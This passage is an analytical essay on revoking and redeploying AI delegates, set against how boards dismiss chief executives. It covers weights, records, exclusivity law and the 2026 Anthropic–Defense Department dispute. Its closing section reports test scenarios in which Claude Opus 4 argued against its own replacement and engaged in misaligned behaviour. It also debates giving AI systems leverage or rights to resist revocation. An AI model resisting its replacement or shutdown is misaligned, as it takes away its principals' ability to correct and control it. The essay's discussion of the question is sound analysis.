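One company's contract with its chief executive won't have effects on that scale, since these studies concern laws that cover everybody in a state. But patenting also fell within listed companies, even though they were spending more on research, so a research company that makes it hard for all its scientists to leave may lose some of its own future inventions.

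### When the board is the problem

The directors in the examples so far were right to want a new leader. But a board can be incompetent or vindictive, and then the staff's freedom to leave with the leader may be the only thing that stops it. That freedom matters most in a nonprofit that has no members to vote the directors out. The OpenAI employees who signed the letter in November 2023 claimed to be in this position.

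Freedom to leave also helps the public learn what is happening inside a company. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CNBC. Someone who had signed one of the company's lifelong promises not to criticize it would have risked a great deal by writing that. If a board discourages people from leaving and keeps those who do leave quiet, it may feel more secure but learn less about its own company.

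Washington's legislators called the idea that even high earners bargain over non-competes "largely a legal fiction". They are probably right about a junior researcher with a standard contract, but a chief executive with a lawyer probably does bargain.

The objection is strong against terms that stop staff from leaving or speaking out, and much weaker against garden leave for the leader alone. Spreading know-how leaves employees free to resign if they think the directors have behaved badly. It also helps the company survive more of those resignations, which is unfortunate if the employees are right. But employees are sometimes protecting a share sale, or a leader who has misled the board, and if the company can't survive any resignations, the directors can't act on what they know.

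## Whether another principal could redeploy a revoked AI delegate

A chief executive is a delegate, someone who makes decisions on behalf of a principal, the person or body that grants the authority. Companies and governments now give some authority to AI systems too, making them AI delegates. Revocation is the principal's withdrawal of that authority, and redeployment is another principal's use of the revoked delegate or a copy of it. A principal that expects redeployment to hurt it may delay revocation, much as a board may delay dismissing a leader who would join a competitor.

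Suppose a furniture retailer lets an AI system negotiate with its 400 suppliers and place orders. Over a year, the system records the lowest price it thinks each supplier will accept. The retailer then decides that another system would do the job better and revokes the first system's authority. The retailer's risk from a competitor depends on what that competitor can obtain.

### What a competitor would need

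A human buyer who changes jobs takes her skill, memory and contacts with her. An AI delegate consists of separate parts that different companies may control.

| Part | What revocation does to it | How a competitor could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model | Nothing | From anyone who has a copy and may share it |
| Memory and records built up in service | Nothing, unless the principal also removes them | From whoever stores them, at the risk of a trade-secrets claim |
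| Credentials, such as passwords and authority to pay | Cancels them | By issuing its own |
| Surrounding software, such as instructions and links to databases | Disconnects it from the principal's systems | By buying or rebuilding it |
| Computing power | Frees what the system was using | By renting it |
| The people who run the system | Nothing | By hiring them |

Revocation by itself reliably cuts off only the AI delegate's credentials, and a competitor doesn't need those to redeploy the system. Even cutting them off takes some care, because a supplier who doesn't know about the revocation may keep accepting the system's orders.

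The records probably matter most to the retailer. Its competitor may be able to rent an equally good negotiator from several companies, but not one with notes on those 400 suppliers. If the retailer stores the notes on its own computers, it keeps them, whereas no board can make a dismissed chief executive forget what she knows. The retailer is worse off if somebody has trained the model further on the notes, because what the model learned is then part of the weights and goes wherever the weights go.

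The retailer also has engineers who know how to set up the system and where it tends to go wrong. In California, where section 16600 voids non-compete agreements, a competitor can hire them as soon as they leave. If the model is easy to rent, losing these engineers may hurt the retailer more than losing the model.

### If the principal holds the only weights

If a retailer trained the model itself and never gave anyone a copy, no competitor can redeploy the system unless the retailer agrees or somebody steals the weights. The retailer can switch the system off, store it or give it a smaller job. It loses the system's services but has no competitive harm to weigh against the gain from a better replacement.

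AI developers are in this position when they withdraw their own models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers the model to all paying users of its chat service and, on request, to software developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

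An owner who keeps a revoked model's weights can easily bring it back if the replacement disappoints, whereas Apple had to buy a company to get Steve Jobs back. Anthropic called preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step" and explained that it retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in line with their number. The owner of a stored model therefore mainly needs computing power to redeploy it.

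The drawback is that someone else could obtain the stored weights, for instance by stealing them or buying the company. Anthropic's promise covers at least its own lifetime, but who controls the weights would matter most if the company failed or changed owners.

### If the principal rents a model that serves others

A furniture retailer is more likely to rent a model than to train one. A rented model's owner can redeploy it at any time and may already rent it to the retailer's competitors. The retailer can't prevent this unless its contract gives it that right.

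But the retailer also has little reason to let redeployment affect its decision. In the dismissal inequality, competitive harm counts only if the dismissal causes it. A competitor that already rents the same model will keep renting it whether or not the retailer revokes its own system's authority. The retailer does lose what it spent adapting the model to its business, and perhaps its records if the model's owner stores them.

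If the retailer has paid the owner not to serve competitors, however, ending the contract lets them use the model, just as dismissing a chief executive lets rivals hire that person. Exclusivity protects the retailer while it uses the model, but it also gives the retailer a reason not to drop the model.

The retailer might therefore go on paying for a model it no longer uses. Suppose that, like the invented firm in earlier examples, it is worth 70 with its present delegate and would be worth 100 with a better one. If a competitor's use of the old model would cost it 20, ending the contract leaves it worth 80. If the competitor would pay the owner 12 for the model, the retailer can match that price and keep the model idle, which leaves it worth 88. (If the competitor would pay 25, matching it leaves the retailer worth only 75, and it does better to let the model go.)

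This amounts to putting the model on garden leave. The retailer avoids some of the problems of doing this with a person, since an idle model doesn't lose its skills or resent its employer. But other companies lose the use of a working system, so a competition authority might look into the arrangement.

### Exclusive contracts between businesses

California voids a chief executive's promise not to work for a competitor, but it may enforce a similar promise from a company that owns an AI model. In *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.*, a case about drug development, the state's supreme court unanimously held that section 16600 covers contracts between businesses (Liu, 2020). But it said courts must judge those restraints by whether they harm competition more than they help it, a test called the rule of reason. The court left in place the strict rule it had set for employees in *Edwards v. Arthur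 Andersen*.

Two biotechnology companies, Ixchel and Forward, were working together on a drug for Friedreich's ataxia, a degenerative nerve disease. Biogen sold a different drug with the same active ingredient. To settle a patent dispute, Biogen agreed to pay Forward $1.25 billion for a licence, and Forward agreed to stop working with Ixchel and to take on no similar project with anyone else. Forward then ended its contract with Ixchel, which allowed it to leave on 60 days' notice. Ixchel said that it could not find another partner and had lost its ability to develop the drug.

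Liu pointed out that exclusive deals can help businesses secure supplies and protect their research from exploitation by a partner. He relied partly on a 1937 decision that upheld a contract under which a merchant bought whiskey only from one distillery and became its only buyer in California. He contrasted it with a 1922 decision against a contract that required a vendor to sell lobsters in one area to a single buyer, because the contract was meant to give that buyer a local monopoly. The court did not decide whether Biogen's agreement with Forward was reasonable.

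The case did not involve AI, so applying it here is an inference. The retailer's contract would restrain a business, the model's owner. The court's concern for employees' right to pursue the work they choose doesn't obviously extend to a system that the law does not regard as having an occupation. Exclusive use of one model looks like the whiskey contract if a dozen comparable models are available, but more like the lobster contract if only that model can do the job and the retailer keeps it from everyone else. A clause that also stopped the owner's engineers from working for a competitor after they left would restrain people, and a California court would probably void it.

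A competitor could pay the owner of a rented delegate to withdraw the model from the retailer, as Biogen paid Forward to end its work with Ixchel. Because Forward could leave at will, Biogen was liable only if it had committed an independently wrongful act, the same test that applies to hiring away at-will employees. A retailer that depends on its delegate should therefore ask for a contract that lets the retailer, but not the owner, end it early.

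### If a partner holds a licence and a copy

Now suppose the retailer developed the model and licensed it to a cloud-computing company, which has its own copy of the weights. The cloud company can keep running its copy after the retailer revokes its own system's authority, and may use the copy for anything the licence allows. Such terms can be broad, as in Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. The retailer can object only to uses outside the licence, and it may need a lawsuit to stop them. It loses exclusivity in every business the licence covers.

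The retailer may not even be able to see what its partner is doing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such a case involving Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model that the US Defense Department used. After supplying the model to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copies in use or read the department's prompts. The department's partners had agreed to a policy on how they could use the model, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

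A partner with a copy still depends on the developer for anything newer. According to the same order, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, because each new version is a newly trained model that completely replaces the old one. If the developer stops supplying new versions, the partner can keep using its copy, but that copy will fall behind as other models improve. How soon that matters depends on the work. The retailer's suppliers may not need a much better negotiator next year, but a cybersecurity firm might find an old model useless within months.

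### If the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights. Any competitor with enough computing power can run the retailer's negotiator if its weights are public, and the retailer can't prevent it. The developer may have attached conditions to the download, but it would have to find the people who break them, and it can't recall their copies.

The retailer never had exclusive use of the model, so it loses no exclusivity by revoking the delegate. A competitor that downloads the model gets a negotiator with no knowledge of the 400 suppliers. The retailer's advantage lies in its records, its software and any further training it did, so it has to protect those. Unlike a company that rents a model, it also has its own copy, which nobody can take away.

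### How copying differs from leaving

When TCW dismissed Jeffrey Gundlach, it lost his work and his new firm gained it. But an AI model can be copied, so a competitor can use the copy while the first principal keeps using the original. The first principal then loses only exclusivity, and it may lose that even if it never revokes the model. A threat to work for a competitor protects the delegate from revocation only if keeping the delegate would prevent that work.

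Copies can also do more harm than one dismissed leader, who has only so many hours in the day. Like the star analysts who changed banks alone, a copied model without its records and software would probably do worse at first. But a competitor that obtained the model, records and software could run as many copies as its computers could support.

Employees who might follow a leader have to guess what their colleagues will do. Copies with one owner don't have this coordination problem, because the owner can withdraw them all with a single decision. Suppose rented copies do all the work of the invented firm's staff, and their owner threatens to withdraw them all if the firm replaces the copy that acts as chief executive. Losing them would cost 60, so the firm would be worth 40 after the replacement, compared with 70 now. The break-even departure share doesn't help the firm here, because either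 all the copies will leave or none will.

The owner might still not carry out the threat. Withdrawing the copies would cost it the firm's fees, so the owner would probably back down unless other customers wanted the same computing power. Renting from two owners would make the threat much weaker, though the firm might then have to pay for more software and training.

In this example, the AI system's owner makes the threat. An AI system currently has no recognized legal right to resign, make a contract or keep what it earns. In Hart and Moore's model, an entrepreneur could walk out on an investor because nobody could seize the entrepreneur's human capital, but a company can own an AI system's weights and offer them to another customer. The owner therefore normally has the outside option and the leverage that comes with it.

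### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In their 2026 break, Anthropic and the Defense Department, an owner and a very powerful principal, tested each other's outside options. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

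Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and said that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Those vendors were his outside option. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he said, he would bar it from government work as a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. No board could make the second threat to a chief executive, since a company can't force someone to keep working for it.

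Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

Trump's order revoked Claude's place in government, while Hegseth's order reached customers who wanted to keep using Claude. Hegseth's order therefore worked like an attempt to prevent redeployment, although his department's stated fear was that Anthropic would tamper with the model. It also threatened Anthropic's outside option of selling Claude to everyone else. Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood, at least ten times the most it could have earned from the July agreement. More than 100 business customers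 wrote to Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. An owner that wanted to use its customer's dependence as leverage would have made that move harder. But the six-month phase-out suggests that the department could not do without Claude immediately. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally named Anthropic a risk, one of his officials was still emailing Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

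Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws, and it has so far won one case and lost the other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the measures were unlawful. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, denied the company a hearing, and gone beyond what the supply-chain statute allows. The judge accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that the statute did not let it make every defense contractor stop dealing with Anthropic.

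The appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported on April 8 that three judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. In weighing the two sides, the judges described what was at stake for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

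On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with copies already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. An owner therefore keeps some influence over a delegate even after handing over a copy, although the department tests each new model before using it, according to the California order.

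Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

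For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't keep Claude from other customers. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the California case conceded that contractors could use Claude for work outside the department. Hegseth had announced a far broader restriction in February. A private company has even less power over other people's suppliers. It could ask its own contractors to promise not to use a model, but a California court could test that promise under the rule of reason.

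Revocation can also cut a principal off from the owner's next model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks the company's chief executive was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it, according to news reports cited in the California order.

### When the system itself could gain leverage

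An AI system might gain some leverage if it could influence where it works, for example through its popularity. Anthropic chose to keep Claude Opus 3 available partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and a company that withdrew such a model might lose customers, as Saatchi & Saatchi did when its chairman left. But customers' attachment to a model mostly strengthens its owner, which can charge those customers for access or move them to a newer model.

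Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. In 2025 it said it did not commit to acting on them. When Opus 3 asked for a way to keep sharing its reflections, Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter, which staff review and post by hand. The company can refuse the next request, and the model cannot take that request to anyone else.

A system without an outside option may still resist revocation. Anthropic reported that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other choice. Invented scenarios are weak evidence of what a model would do in real use, but they suggest that a system with no acceptable alternative might be harder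 to replace.

If someone copied an AI system without authorization, neither its owner nor its first principal could decide whom the copy worked for, so revocation would be much less effective.

Changes in the law could openly create an outside option by letting a system make contracts, keep part of what it earned and choose its next principal. The best argument for allowing this is that a system with a good position to move to would have less reason to resist revocation, much like the leader who goes quietly. A system with enforceable rights could also sell its cooperation, for example by handing over its records in good order for a payment it could trust the principal to make.

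There are several objections:

- An AI system with a good outside option would give its principal the problem that boards already have with their leaders. A principal might keep a bad delegate because it feared where the delegate would go, and many copies could make the same threat to many principals at once.
- It isn't clear who would be bound. If a thousand copies of a model are running and one signs a contract, the law would have to decide whether the others, or a retrained version, must honor it.
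- Contract law relies heavily on damages. A system with no property can't pay them, and one that builds up enough property to pay would also have more power to resist its principal.
- The developer shapes what the system asks for. A developer could train a model to prefer the customers that the developer favors, and the model's right to choose would then mostly serve the developer.

Asking the system what it wants does not easily answer the last objection. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers in a retirement interview can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company. The company also trained the model's preferences into it, whereas a human leader's preferences usually have causes other than training by her employer.

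The argument from quiet exits depends on where the system would go, as it does for a human leader. A guarantee that its owner will preserve its weights or give it harmless work after revocation could reduce its reason to resist without helping a competitor. But a right to choose any new principal would let it work for its former principal's worst enemy.
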